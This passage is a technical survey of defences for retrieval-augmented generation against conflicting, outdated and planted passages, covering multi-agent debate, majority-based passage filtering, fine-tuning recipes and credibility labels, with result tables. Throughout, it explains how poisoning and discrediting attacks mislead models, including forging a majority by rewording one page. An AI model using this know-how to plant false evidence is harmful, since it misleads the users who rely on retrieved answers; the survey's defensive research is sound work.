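Voting can discard a correct answer when a question has more than one. A search for when Michael Jordan was born may return pages about the basketball player, born in 1963, and the professor Michael I. Jordan, born in 1956. If most of the pages are about the player, the vote discards 1956, although it is correct for the professor.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, replaced the vote with a debate. In their system, MADAM-RAG, a separate copy of the model, called an agent, answers from each document. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with its reasons. The agents read this and may revise their answers. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. In the Jordan example, a third document gives 1998. The debate can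 establish that 1963 and 1956 belong to different people, and that 1998 is a rival claim about the player.

Their own test set, RAMDocs, has 500 ambiguous questions with an average of 2.2 valid answers each, and the documents supplied with them include false and irrelevant ones. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false ones. They also used AmbigDocs, which has ambiguous questions without planted falsehoods, and part of FaithEval, where documents conflict but only one answer is right. The table gives accuracy when the model reads all the documents together and when it uses debate.

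| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3 → 43.1 | 54.2 → 58.2 | 32.6 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 20.6 → 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0 → 38.5 | 51.5 → 63.0 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

Debate helped every model on every dataset, but least on RAMDocs, where it has to both preserve minority answers and reject false ones. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues supported one valid answer with a single document and the other with one to three. Accuracy with the ordinary prompt fell by up to 8 points as the support became more uneven, while accuracy with debate changed much less. When they instead added up to three false documents to two true ones, accuracy with the ordinary prompt fell by 46 points. Debate also lost accuracy but remained more accurate than the ordinary prompt.

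Korn's independent version of MADAM-RAG did much worse. With no false passages, it answered 56.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.0% for ordinary RAG using the same GPT-5-mini, and it gave no definite answer to 41.4%. Korn warns that differences from the original may explain some of this. In particular, the agents in Korn's version read each other's raw answers rather than the aggregator's summary.

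The discrediting attack succeeded against debate 45.5% of the time, a little over half its success rate against ordinary RAG. Most of those successes seem to be responses that gave both answers without choosing between them. Only 14 of the 921 responses were plainly wrong, compared with 668 for ordinary RAG. Debate often left the user to decide, which is right for an ambiguous question, but most of the Natural Questions in Korn's test have one answer.

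### Combining passages before answering

Running the model once per passage is slow, so *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement among the passages themselves. It turns each passage into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and forms every subset of a given size, such as the 56 subsets of three that eight passages allow. It then finds the subset closest to more than half of the others and combines that subset's embeddings into a single weighted average, which the model uses to answer.

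The method relies on most subsets containing no false passage. Eight passages form 56 subsets of three. One false passage leaves 35 of these clean, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. Twelve passages form 220 subsets, and most remain clean with two false passages (120) but not with three (84).

The next table compares the methods under an attack with a 20% poisoning rate. Each cell gives accuracy without the attack, accuracy with it, and the attack success rate in brackets. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

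| Model and questions | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, keywords | PRA-RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 61 → 26 (46) | 67 → 66 (9) | 60 → 62 (1) |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 55 → 17 (48) | 57 → 56 (24) | 49 → 37 (3) |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 67 → 31 (45) | 48 → 40 (8) | 53 → 49 (1) |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 55 → 23 (43) | 44 → 31 (10) | 50 → 49 (0) |

PRA-RAG gave the fewest planted answers in all four tests. It was more accurate than RobustRAG on Vicuna-7B but less accurate on Mistral-7B, where it trailed by 19 points on HotpotQA under attack. It was faster, taking about 6 seconds per question on Natural Questions compared with RobustRAG's 27.

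PRA-RAG also has a certificate, but it only limits how far a false passage can move the combined embedding and doesn't directly guarantee any level of accuracy. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the limit averaged 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) under one of the attacks. Two embeddings can be at most 180 degrees apart, so a shift within the limit could still change the meaning and therefore the answer.

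*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to remove passages. A separate open model reads the question with each passage in turn, and the software records how the passage shifts that model's internal activity. The software drops passages whose shift is far from the majority's, and the answering model reads at most half of the original passages (rounded up). The proof that this removes every false passage assumes that fewer than half of the passages are false and that each false passage produces a shift clearly different from those of the true passages.

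### Questions that need several passages

Suppose the question is where the head of Norvane Pumps was born. One passage names Lang as the head of the company, and another gives Lang's birthplace as Gdańsk. Neither passage answers the question alone, so a model that processes them separately outputs "I don't know" both times. Processing passages in larger groups helps only if these two are ranked close enough to be in the same group.

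Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on questions that don't need this kind of combination. They suggest splitting a harder question into simple ones (here, who runs the company and then where that person was born) and voting on the answers to each. Each step would add delay and another chance of error.

The HotpotQA results above don't show clearly how serious the problem is. Without an attack, RobustRAG scored 57% on Mistral-7B and ordinary RAG scored 55%. On Vicuna-7B, RobustRAG scored 11 points lower than ordinary RAG, but it scored 19 points lower on Natural Questions with the same model, so the need to combine passages can't explain most of that gap. Perhaps the models had learned some of the connecting facts in training, or a single passage often contained enough to guess the answer.

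### False majorities

All these methods fail once false passages outnumber true ones. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of its ten passages are corrupt. An attacker can produce those five by rewording a single page, because each version gets its own vote.

Reading the passages together doesn't solve this either, because repetition can be at least as persuasive to a model as independent support. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to disputed yes-or-no questions. The models changed their answers in 70–77% of cases when the documents were paraphrases of one text, and in 63–68% when they were different texts. When a model changed its answer, it took about two paraphrases, compared with about one and a half distinct documents.

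A developer could group the passages by publisher and give each publisher one vote, as RA-RAG does for each source. This would stop a forger with one website, but a forger with five websites could still get five votes.

### The lone correct source

An outdated majority, such as the nine old profiles that name Ruiz, does the same damage without any forgery. A certificate against one corrupt passage proves that no single passage can change the answer, including a true one. With nine profiles supporting it, "Ruiz" would be strongly certified, and the system would keep giving that answer until enough newer pages appeared.

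Changing how the answers are combined makes little difference. ReliabilityRAG compares a consistent set of nine passages with a set of one and uses rank only to break ties, so rank has no effect here. In RAGSentinel, the lone announcement would probably look like an outlier. The announcement is more likely to prevail in a debate, because the agent that holds it can point to its date and the others can change their answers.

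A sufficiently trusted source can also determine the answer if the method uses its weight for more than breaking ties. Suppose ReliabilityRAG's sampling version gave the company's own announcement a weight of 0.6 and divided the remaining 0.4 among the nine profiles. On average, about 7 of the 20 pairs would contain only the announcement, 10 would contain the announcement and a profile, and 3 would contain only profiles. The final answer would probably be Lang. But a forged press release with the same weight would be just as likely to determine the answer, so the method depends on accurate scores.

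The wording of the passage isn't enough to determine whether it is true. A genuine announcement may well state that older pages are out of date and that the latest information names someone else, which is almost exactly the wording of Korn's discrediting passages. A system that learned to reject such statements would reject many true corrections.

A system could also search again instead of settling the disagreement by a vote. Korn tested a version of GPT-5-mini that could search the collection any number of times. Without an attack, it answered 92.4% of the questions correctly. Plain false passages misled it on 14.9% of the questions it could otherwise answer, compared with 49.3% for ordinary RAG, and discrediting passages misled it on 43.8%, compared with 81.9%. The median response took 11.0 seconds instead of 6.4. Almost all the other pages in the collection were right, and Korn did not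 include any true corrections, so it is unclear whether more searching would have found support for Lang or just more old pages naming Ruiz.

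## Fine-tuning on irrelevant and counterfactual passages

A developer who can change a model's parameters can fine-tune it on questions paired with good and bad passages and the answer it should give in each case. Researchers have published methods for this since at least 2022. Most of the methods use similar passages, but they differ in what they train the model to answer when the passage is false.

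### Building the training set

A recipe starts from questions with known answers and goes through steps like these:

1. Ask the model each question with no passage and record its answer, to find out which facts it already knows.
2. Retrieve a helpful passage, one that supports the right answer.
3. Add distractors. Low-ranked search results for the same question make hard distractors, because they share its subject. Passages retrieved for a different question make easy ones.
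4. Write a counterfactual passage, one altered to support a different answer. A language model proposes a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, and then software swaps it into the helpful passage or the model rewrites the whole text around it.
5. Shuffle the passages. *OpenDecoder* (2026) replaces the second half of the search results with weaker passages and can then mix up the order, so that the model doesn't learn to rely on position.
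6. Choose the target answer for each combination.

Fine-tuning then lowers the loss −log p(y | c, q), where q is the question, c the passages and y the target answer. Training on the same q and c can therefore produce opposite behaviors, depending on y. Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day, and the model can already answer it correctly without the passages.

| Passage | Target that teaches obedience | Target that teaches resistance |
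| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful: Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours | Jupiter | Jupiter |
| Distractor: a page about Jupiter's moons | Jupiter | Jupiter |
| Counterfactual: Saturn turns once every nine hours | Saturn | Jupiter |

Only the last row differs. Researchers who choose the false answer, "Saturn", want the altered passage to represent news that the model hasn't learned yet, such as Lang's appointment at Norvane Pumps. Those who choose "Jupiter" want it to represent a forgery. An altered passage with no date or publisher could represent either.

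### KAFT and obedience to relevant passages

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, chose obedience. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), trains a model to give first priority to a relevant passage, second to its own memory and last to an irrelevant passage. A passage counts as relevant if it logically implies an answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. If M is the original model and M′ the fine-tuned one, the targets are

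M′(c + q) = the passage's answer, if c is relevant, and

M′(c + q) = M(q), if c is irrelevant or empty.

The second line uses the model's own earlier answer, right or wrong, so the researchers had to build a separate training set for each model. Each target also ends with a short tag, such as "from context" or "irrelevant context", that shows how the model should classify the passage.

The counterfactual examples used answers from T5, an older Google model, which was prompted to play a game of writing fake answers. For a question about where officials met to dissolve the Warsaw Pact, the real answer is Hungary and the fake one was Russia, so "Russia" replaced every "Hungary" in the passage. According to the published mixing weights, only about one training example in twenty was counterfactual.

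They compared KAFT with noisy fine-tuning, in which the target is always the true answer even if the passage doesn't contain it. With Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, KAFT did 24 times better at giving the altered passage's answer to questions that the original models could all answer from memory. It did 6 times better at not taking an answer from a passage that was on the right subject but didn't contain one. KAFT models rarely memorised the fake answers. When asked the same questions with no passage, the largest model gave the fake answer 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% before training.

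Removing mismatched examples from the training set also made models follow altered passages more often, even when the set contained no such passages. The table shows how often two models gave the altered answer after four kinds of training without counterfactual examples.

| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT targets, crude relevance filter | 20% | 51% |
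| KAFT targets, stricter filter | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT targets, noisiest question set removed | 52% | 69% |

The noisiest dataset was TriviaQA, whose passages come from a search system and may mention the answer without supporting it. When a passage doesn't support the target answer, the model can produce that answer only from memory, so it learns to rely on memory in general.

Li, Rawat and colleagues treat a high score on their main measure, controllability, as good, but when an attacker has forged the passage, the same score is the success rate of a targeted attack. KAFT trains a model to tell relevant text from irrelevant text, which doesn't teach it to reject a forgery that is relevant to the question. The researchers note that some contexts may be untrustworthy, and suggest extending their ranking to several sources of different quality, some above the model's memory and some below it.

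### Training on distractors

Two later methods, both now mostly of historical interest, dealt only with unhelpful passages. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions in a few hours at most. Each question came with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability, and the target was always the right answer. For questions that need several steps, an OpenAI model wrote the intermediate questions and answers. If a dataset had no intermediate answers to check these against, the researchers kept only the questions on which five attempts agreed.

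With top search results on Natural Questions, the trained model scored 45.7%, while the best-prompted Llama-2-70B, more than five times its size, scored 42.4%. Compared with fine-tuning the same model only on top results, including distractors raised scores, averaged over the question sets, by 0.2 points when the test passage was a top result, 0.4 when it was low-ranked and 3.2 when it was random. The distractors therefore helped mainly when the search failed completely.

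*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to answer questions about one fixed collection, such as a firm's documents. Each training question comes with a helpful document and four distractors, and the target is a chain of thought, written by GPT-4, that quotes the helpful document before giving the answer. In some examples, the helpful document is missing but the target stays the same, so the model has to memorise the answer. The share of examples with the helpful document that worked best ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the question set.

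The table gives accuracy for Llama-2-7B. The last three columns are questions about which software function to call, based on documentation.

| Model | PubMed | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, with documents | 58.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuned without documents, tested without | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Fine-tuned without documents, tested with | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
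| RAFT, tested with documents | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

The untrained model's near-zero scores come largely from answers in the wrong format. In the two middle rows, a model trained without documents often did worse when it received them, so learning to read the documents matters. But on Torch Hub and TensorFlow, RAFT did no better than a model that had learned the answers and received no documents. RAFT may have memorised the collection for those questions. If so, it might keep giving the old answer after someone corrects a manual. RAFT's training examples with no helpful document are also the mismatched kind that made KAFT's models less willing to follow a passage. RAFT was not tested on false or updated documents.

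### Opposite targets for false passages

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang et al., 2024) goes further than KAFT in training models to follow the passages they are given. It addresses models' tendency to rely on outdated knowledge, as when GPT-3.5 answers "Jack Dorsey" despite a retrieved passage that contradicts it. To build their question set, ConFiQA, the researchers collected facts about well-known people and places, had GPT-4 write a description around each one, and then replaced the key name with another. In one passage, Željko Komšić is the president of the United States.

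For each passage, Bi and colleagues wrote two chains of reasoning: a "faithful" one that follows the passage to its false conclusion and a "stubborn" one that reaches the true answer. DPO then makes the faithful one more probable and the stubborn one less so. On single-step questions, this raised the share of Llama-3-8B's responses that gave the passage's answer from 35.8% to 69.7%, and lowered the share that gave the true answer from 44.3% to 12.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the faithful responses alone raised the share giving the passage's answer to only 36.9%. Bi and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the contrast between responses. However, KAFT got large effects from ordinary fine-tuning, so the difference may come from how much training each model received.

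They also checked that the models hadn't lost general knowledge by testing them on multiple-choice questions without passages, and scores changed by about a point on average. However, a model can retain its knowledge and still defer to any passage that contradicts it. This deference suits a trusted, up-to-date collection, but on the open web it would make forged pages more effective.

*RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a similar setup with the opposite target. Robust fine-tuning (RbFT) combines two tasks. In the first, the model labels each of five passages as helpful, possibly relevant but unhelpful, irrelevant, or containing incorrect information. In the second, it answers the question, and the target is the true answer even if some or all of the passages are false. The researchers drew 20,000 questions from three datasets and replaced passages at rates between 20% and 100%. Llama-3.2-3B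 wrote the false passages by inventing a wrong answer and rewriting the original text to fit it.

The next table shows the percentage of answers the same small model got exactly right, averaged over the three sets. Before training and without any passages, it scored 26.5%.

| Passages in the test | Before | After RbFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original search results | 43.8 | 48.4 |
| False passages at a 40% rate | 32.8 | 44.2 |
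| All irrelevant | 7.1 | 28.2 |
| All false | 9.0 | 33.8 |

RbFT improved every row, so it has no break-even point against the untrained model. But that comparison overstates the method's benefit, because any fine-tuning on 18,000 questions teaches the expected answer format, and Tu and colleagues didn't train a control on ordinary questions alone. The closest substitute is a version trained on the labelling task and on answering with unaltered passages. It scored 49.7% on the original search results, slightly better than the full recipe, and 22.7% when all passages were false. Training on the answering task alone gave 42.7% and 30.3%. Most of the resistance to false passages therefore came from practice at answering despite them, and the labelling task seems to have prevented a loss of accuracy on good passages.

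### Newer recipes

*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete two-sided test. Its method, TRACE, first has the model to be trained debate its answer with a stronger critic, while a third model decides when to stop. The debate exposes the wrong answers the model is prone to accept and the points where it abandons a right one. TRACE then labels each question by whether the model's memory, the passage or both support the true answer, and discards questions where neither does.

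Training raises the probability of the right answer y⁺ in the usual way. It also lowers the probability of a tempting wrong answer y⁻ by adding the loss −log(1 − p(y⁻)), averaged over the tokens of y⁻. The debate isn't needed after training. The table gives exact-match accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on single-step ConFiQA questions, this time scored against the true answer.

| Method | True passage | False passage |
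| --- | --- | --- |
| No passage | 39.9 | 42.7 |
| Ordinary prompt | 76.4 | 24.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.8 | 35.9 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 80.0 | 44.6 |
| TRACE | 91.9 | 44.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more resistant to false passages but somewhat less accurate with true ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 19% of passages are false. TRACE improved accuracy with both kinds of passage. Its accuracy with false passages is about the same as the untrained model's accuracy from memory, which is roughly the most that source selection alone can achieve. The first column also shows that the trained model correctly answered at least 86% of the questions the untrained model missed without a passage, even if it kept all of the untrained model's correct answers. Some of those misses may have been right answers in the wrong form.

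TRACE does less well on other tests. On multi-step questions with one false step, Knowledgeable-R1 resisted the false step better than TRACE (55.4% against 50.2%). On HotpotQA, where useful passages come mixed with distractors, TRACE did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on this model. Training on conflicts also made models cut answers short, giving "Fort Dear" for "Fort Dearborn". In tests on another model, removing the part of TRACE that discourages early stopping lowered scores by 4.1 points on average, compared with 2.8 for removing the debate.

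Training on distractors now extends to agents that search repeatedly. In *RAGShaper* (2026), average accuracy fell from 48.8% to 33.8% when the training examples contained only clean searches. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) trains reasoning models on random documents, old chat histories and hard distractors, and rewards their reasoning using hints about the useful information. But *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that some specially designed fine-tuning methods help modern models less, so the gains from 2023 and 2024 may not carry over to them.

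### What each recipe does

| Recipe | Distractors | False passages | True corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KAFT | Ignores them 6 times better than noisy fine-tuning (PaLM 540B) | Follows them by design, 24 times better than noisy fine-tuning | Untested with real updates |
| Yoran and colleagues | 3.2 points better with random passages than training on top results only | Untested | Untested |
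| RAFT | HotpotQA 4.4 → 35.3, compared with fine-tuning without documents | Untested | Untested |
| Context-DPO | Untested separately | Follows them by design, 35.8 → 69.7 (Llama-3-8B) | Untested with real updates |
| RbFT | All irrelevant: 7.1 → 28.2 | All false: 9.0 → 33.8 | Untested separately; ordinary search results 43.8 → 48.4 |
| TRACE | Irrelevant medical text: 39.2 → 48.0 | 24.9 → 44.9 | True passages 76.4 → 91.9 |

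### Learning the style of the falsehoods

Training rewards any clue that separates true passages from false ones, including clues that won't exist outside the training set. RbFT's false passages all come from one small model, in both training and testing, while its true ones are unedited Wikipedia text. After training, Llama answered more questions correctly with five false passages than with five irrelevant ones (33.8% against 28.2%). The false passages may have helped by keeping names and dates from the originals. Llama may also have learned to recognise rewritten passages and rule out the answers they supported. Testing on false passages from a different source could separate the two explanations.

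Swapped names leave another kind of clue. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) notes that one common test set replaces a name only at its first mention, so the rest of the passage still describes the original person or place. Such passages are less persuasive than fluent ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models tested by Longpre and colleagues ignored name-swapped passages about 47% of the time, while those tested by Xie et al. adopted fluent counter-evidence about 96% of the time. This difference may also explain why GPT-4o gave the false answer to only 12.1% of ConFiQA's single-step questions, yet kept few right answers when it read the false passages that Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite. Training a model to resist swapped names therefore gives it practice on falsehoods that are easier to reject.

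Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, showed how strongly a model can come to rely on such shortcuts. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B to answer when a passage contains enough information and to say "I don't know" when it doesn't. In one version, all the sufficient passages came with multi-step questions and all the insufficient ones with single-step questions. The model learned to refuse based on the kind of question. It refused 61.7% of the single-step questions that it could have answered from the passage, up from 6.0%, and still answered 63.4% of the multi-step questions whose passages were insufficient. When every question appeared with both kinds of passage, wrongful refusals were 7.7% on single-step and 10.6% on multi-step questions, and unsupported answers fell to 13.7% and 18.1%, respectively.

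The same pairing should protect a set of true and false passages, as long as one model writes both versions in the same style, as in Lai and Huang's test passages. A second safeguard is to use different models to write the training and test text. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) used an Alibaba model to write misleading additions to its training questions and GPT-4o to write those for its test questions.

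### Ignoring the passages altogether

Resistant targets give a question the same answer whichever passage comes with it, so a model that can already answer the question, or memorises the answer during training, can reach a low loss without using the passage. KAFT avoids this because its target changes with the passage. RbFT's model evidently still used the passages, since it scored 20 points higher with real search results than with irrelevant ones, but its targets don't guarantee this.

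General training can also make a model rely less on its context. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites evidence from Goyal and colleagues that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can do this when the context conflicts with what the model has memorised. *ConvMem* (2026) describes an agent trained with reinforcement learning that answered "Levni Yilmaz" even though the document in front of it named the filmmaker Lev Yilmaz. The agent had apparently memorised a typing error in the dataset's answer list.

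To prevent this, a developer can include many questions that the model gets wrong without a passage and pair them with true passages, so that it must read the passage to answer correctly. TRACE does this with its "external" label. The test set needs facts that appear nowhere in the training set, or answers memorised in training will be mistaken for answers read from the passage.

### Questions the model could never answer

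Training on resistant targets assumes that the model has a better source for the answer than the false passage. Before RbFT training, Llama could answer only about a quarter of the questions from memory. If Tu and colleagues used their five replacement rates equally often, about 28% of the training questions kept none of their original passages, and roughly a fifth of the answering examples had a target answer that was in neither the passages nor the model's memory. Such examples train the model to guess confidently or to memorise another fact.

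Yoran and colleagues tried to avoid this by dropping single-step questions that a larger OpenAI model couldn't answer, but that model's knowledge is a poor guide to Llama-2-13B's. TRACE checks the model's own answer and drops the question if that answer is wrong and the passage doesn't support the right one. This keeps such questions out of the training data, but the model is never shown what to do in that situation. When the passage is irrelevant, KAFT trains the model to give its own closed-book answer, or "unsure" if it had declined to answer.

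The number of refusal examples also has to be limited. Zhang, Peng and colleagues found that adding more examples with "I don't know" as the target reduced invented answers but made the model refuse questions that its passages did answer. Refusal works only when the model can detect that something is missing. A false passage about an unfamiliar company looks complete, and if the training set pairs it with "I don't know", the model will learn to refuse the true version as well, unless the passage carries other evidence of its reliability, such as a credibility label.

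## Making a model use credibility labels

A credibility label adds information that a passage's text may not contain, such as its age or its publisher's record. The label helps only if it changes the model's answers. A developer can write the label into the prompt, fine-tune the model on labelled passages, or leave the text unchanged and use a credibility score to adjust the model's attention to each passage.

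### Labels in the prompt

Pan and colleagues put a credibility level in front of each passage, such as "Low credibility of text", and instructed the model to use the passages together with their credibility. They tested six models from 2023 that had not been trained on such labels, and compared the results with those for the same passages without labels. The table counts how many results rose and how many fell with the labels.

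| Question sets | Rose | Fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News with fake articles | 6 | 0 |
| Recent events, with outdated articles | 6 | 0 |
| ASQA (ambiguous questions) | 6 | 0 |
| RGB (noisy passages) | 3 | 3 |
| HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue | 7 | 10 |

Credibility labels raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by nearly 18 points on the news questions, where three of every four articles were fake, but lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 31.2% to 17.6%.

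The last row covers questions that require combining documents. The labels there reflect only how well each document matches the question, which probably explains the losses. If the question is where the head of Norvane Pumps was born, the passage that gives the birthplace of Lang, the company's head, may never mention Norvane, so it gets a low label even though the answer depends on it.

The news row counts Llama-2-70B as a rise, but the paper's figures for that model conflict. The main results show its score falling from 43.0% without labels to 27.9% with them, while a more detailed breakdown of the same test gives 19.2% without labels. The lower figure is more plausible, because the model scored 27.7% without labels when half the articles were fake and 25.4% when two thirds were, and more fakes seem unlikely to have raised its score to 43%.

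Even where labels helped, the models made limited use of them. Llama-2-70B's 27.9% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On the news questions, putting the most relevant passages first without labels worked better than labelling for five of the six models.

### Credibility-aware generation

Pan and colleagues concluded that models need training to use labels, and called their method credibility-aware generation. It builds a training set from existing questions and passages in four steps:

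1. Split the passages into pieces of two sizes, whole documents and single sentences.
2. Have a retriever score how well each piece matches the question, and sort the pieces into high, medium and low credibility, using either equal-sized groups or equal ranges of scores.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled passages and the right answer, and ask it to explain the answer from the passages and their labels. Because it already has the answer, it doesn't have to work out which passage to believe, which the researchers thought models did badly.
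4. Replace the original short answer with this explanation, and fine-tune the model to produce the explanation from the question and the labelled passages.

If the question is who runs Norvane Pumps, the explanation might cite the sentence in the high-credibility announcement that names Lang, mention that the profile naming Ruiz has low credibility, and conclude that Lang is the chief executive.

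The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning, −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, [c₁, d₁], …, [cₙ, dₙ], y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), with only the labels added to the input. Here x is the question, dⱼ a passage, cⱼ its label and yᵢ the next word of the explanation. Pan and colleagues report about 15,000 training examples. The sources they list add up to 27,440, or 14,888 without a large set of medical questions, so the reported total may leave those questions out.

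The trained models are Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. The control is Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the same questions without credibility labels, with the original short answers as targets. In the table, every model reads labelled passages. The last column shows GPT-3.5, prompted to analyse each document's content and credibility before answering.

| Question set | Llama-2-7B, untrained | Control | Llama-2-7B, trained on labels | GPT-3.5, reasoning prompt |
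| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 37.6 | 37.2 | 50.9 | 46.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.6 | 33.4 | 57.8 | 39.8 |
| MuSiQue | 14.0 | 20.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| ASQA | 39.4 | 30.5 | 49.6 | 44.8 |
| RGB | 71.3 | 66.3 | 89.7 | 88.3 |
| Recent events | 48.6 | 58.9 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| News with fake articles | 21.3 | 38.3 | 44.2 | 45.0 |

The trained model beat the control on all seven sets, by 6 to 24 points. But the control lacks both the labels and the explanations, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The scoring also favours long responses, because it accepts any response that contains the right answer. On ASQA, the trained model's responses averaged 94 words and the control's averaged about three.

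GPT-3.5's results suggest that the explanations account for a good part of the gain. When prompted to write out how it weighed the documents, GPT-3.5 came within about two points of the trained model on the last three sets, with no training on labels. The prompt helped weaker models less. It raised Vicuna-7B's accuracy on the fake news from 27.9% to 39.2%, but lowered Llama-2-13B's accuracy on recent events from 52.0% to 47.8%.

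The trained Llama-2-7B had its smallest lead over the control on fake news, the test closest to the problem of false evidence. The lead may be even smaller, since the detailed breakdown puts the control at 42.7%, only 1.5 points behind. Mistral-7B gained far more, scoring 61.3% after training and 31.5% before it with the same labels, but there was no Mistral control.

Encouragingly, the training carried over to new kinds of label. Labels in the training set reflected only relevance, while those on recent events also reflected age, and those on the fake news reflected the publisher. The models had evidently learned something general about what "high" and "low" mean.

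The fake news test gave every fake a low credibility label, so its scores don't show how the trained models would handle a convincing fake that a scorer had rated highly.

The paper comes closest to testing bad labels when it compares the retriever's labels with perfect ones. Perfect labels raised average accuracy by 14.4 points for the 7B model and 10.3 points for the 13B model, bringing both to 61.0%. Almost all of the improvement came on the two sets that require combining documents. On ASQA, perfect labels added only 0.9 and 1.5 points. The comparison therefore measures how much accuracy a model loses when a useful passage has a low label. A false passage with a high label could do more damage, because it gives the model both a wrong answer and a reason to accept it.

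### Scaling attention by credibility

Instead of fine-tuning a model, *CrAM* lowers the attention weights on passages with low credibility scores as the model runs. Before the model generates a word, each of its many attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier words and passes on more information from words with more weight.

It first rescales the scores for the passages that came with the question:

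s̄ᵢ = (sᵢ − min S) / (max S − min S),

where sᵢ is the score of passage i and S is the set of all the scores. The best passage gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Words outside the passages, such as the question, also get 1. In each chosen head, the method multiplies every word's attention weight by its rescaled score, then divides by the new total so that the weights again add up to 1.

Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day, and one head gives half its attention to a blog that names Saturn.

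| Text | Score | Rescaled | Attention before | Product | Attention after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and instructions | none | 1 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.47 |
| Space agency fact sheet (Jupiter) | 9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.24 |
| Encyclopaedia page (Jupiter) | 6 | 0.625 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.29 |
| Blog (Saturn) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.425, and dividing by that total gives the last column. This head now takes nothing from the blog.

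Heads do different jobs, so the method changes only those that help to produce false answers. It finds them as follows:

1. Give the model a question with one false passage and several true ones, and record the probability P₀ of the false answer.
2. Remove one head's attention to the false passage, leave the other heads alone, and record the new probability P₁.
3. Take P₀ − P₁ as that head's contribution to the false answer. Repeat this for every head, and average over 100 questions.
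4. Rank the heads by contribution, and use another 100 questions to decide how many of the top ones to change.

Most of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 attention heads contributed almost nothing. Changing only the selected heads in that model gave 36.9% accuracy on Natural Questions, compared with 22.4% for changing every head. For Llama-2-13B the difference was only 4.1 points, and on TriviaQA it was 0.4. Finding and choosing Llama-3-8B's heads took about 43 minutes on one graphics processor, using ten example questions instead of 100.

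The main test gave each model four true passages and one false one. Ideal scores were 10 for each true passage and 1 for the false one. In the last two columns, the first figure is the result with ideal scores and the second is the result with scores from GPT-3.5.

| Model and questions | True passages only | False passage, no defence | Scores in the prompt | *CrAM* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
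| Qwen1.5-7B, Natural Questions | 27.6 | 10.5 | 12.2 → 12.5 | 29.1 → 23.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, TriviaQA | 55.3 | 25.0 | 27.4 → 29.7 | 52.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | 28.9 | 11.9 | 12.5 → 11.2 | 33.6 → 25.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 62.5 | 28.0 | 23.1 → 20.5 | 59.9 → 56.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 33.1 | 16.0 | 29.9 → 24.2 | 36.9 → 30.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 64.3 | 36.8 | 53.5 → 49.5 | 64.4 → 62.2 |

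Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B hardly used the scores in the prompt, even when the scores were perfect, but Llama-3-8B, the newest of the three, used them a good deal. Changing the attention worked on all three models. Replacing the perfect scores with GPT-3.5's scores lowered *CrAM*'s results by 6.0 to 8.5 points on Natural Questions and 0.8 to 3.7 on TriviaQA. With either kind of score, *CrAM* still did much better than no defence.

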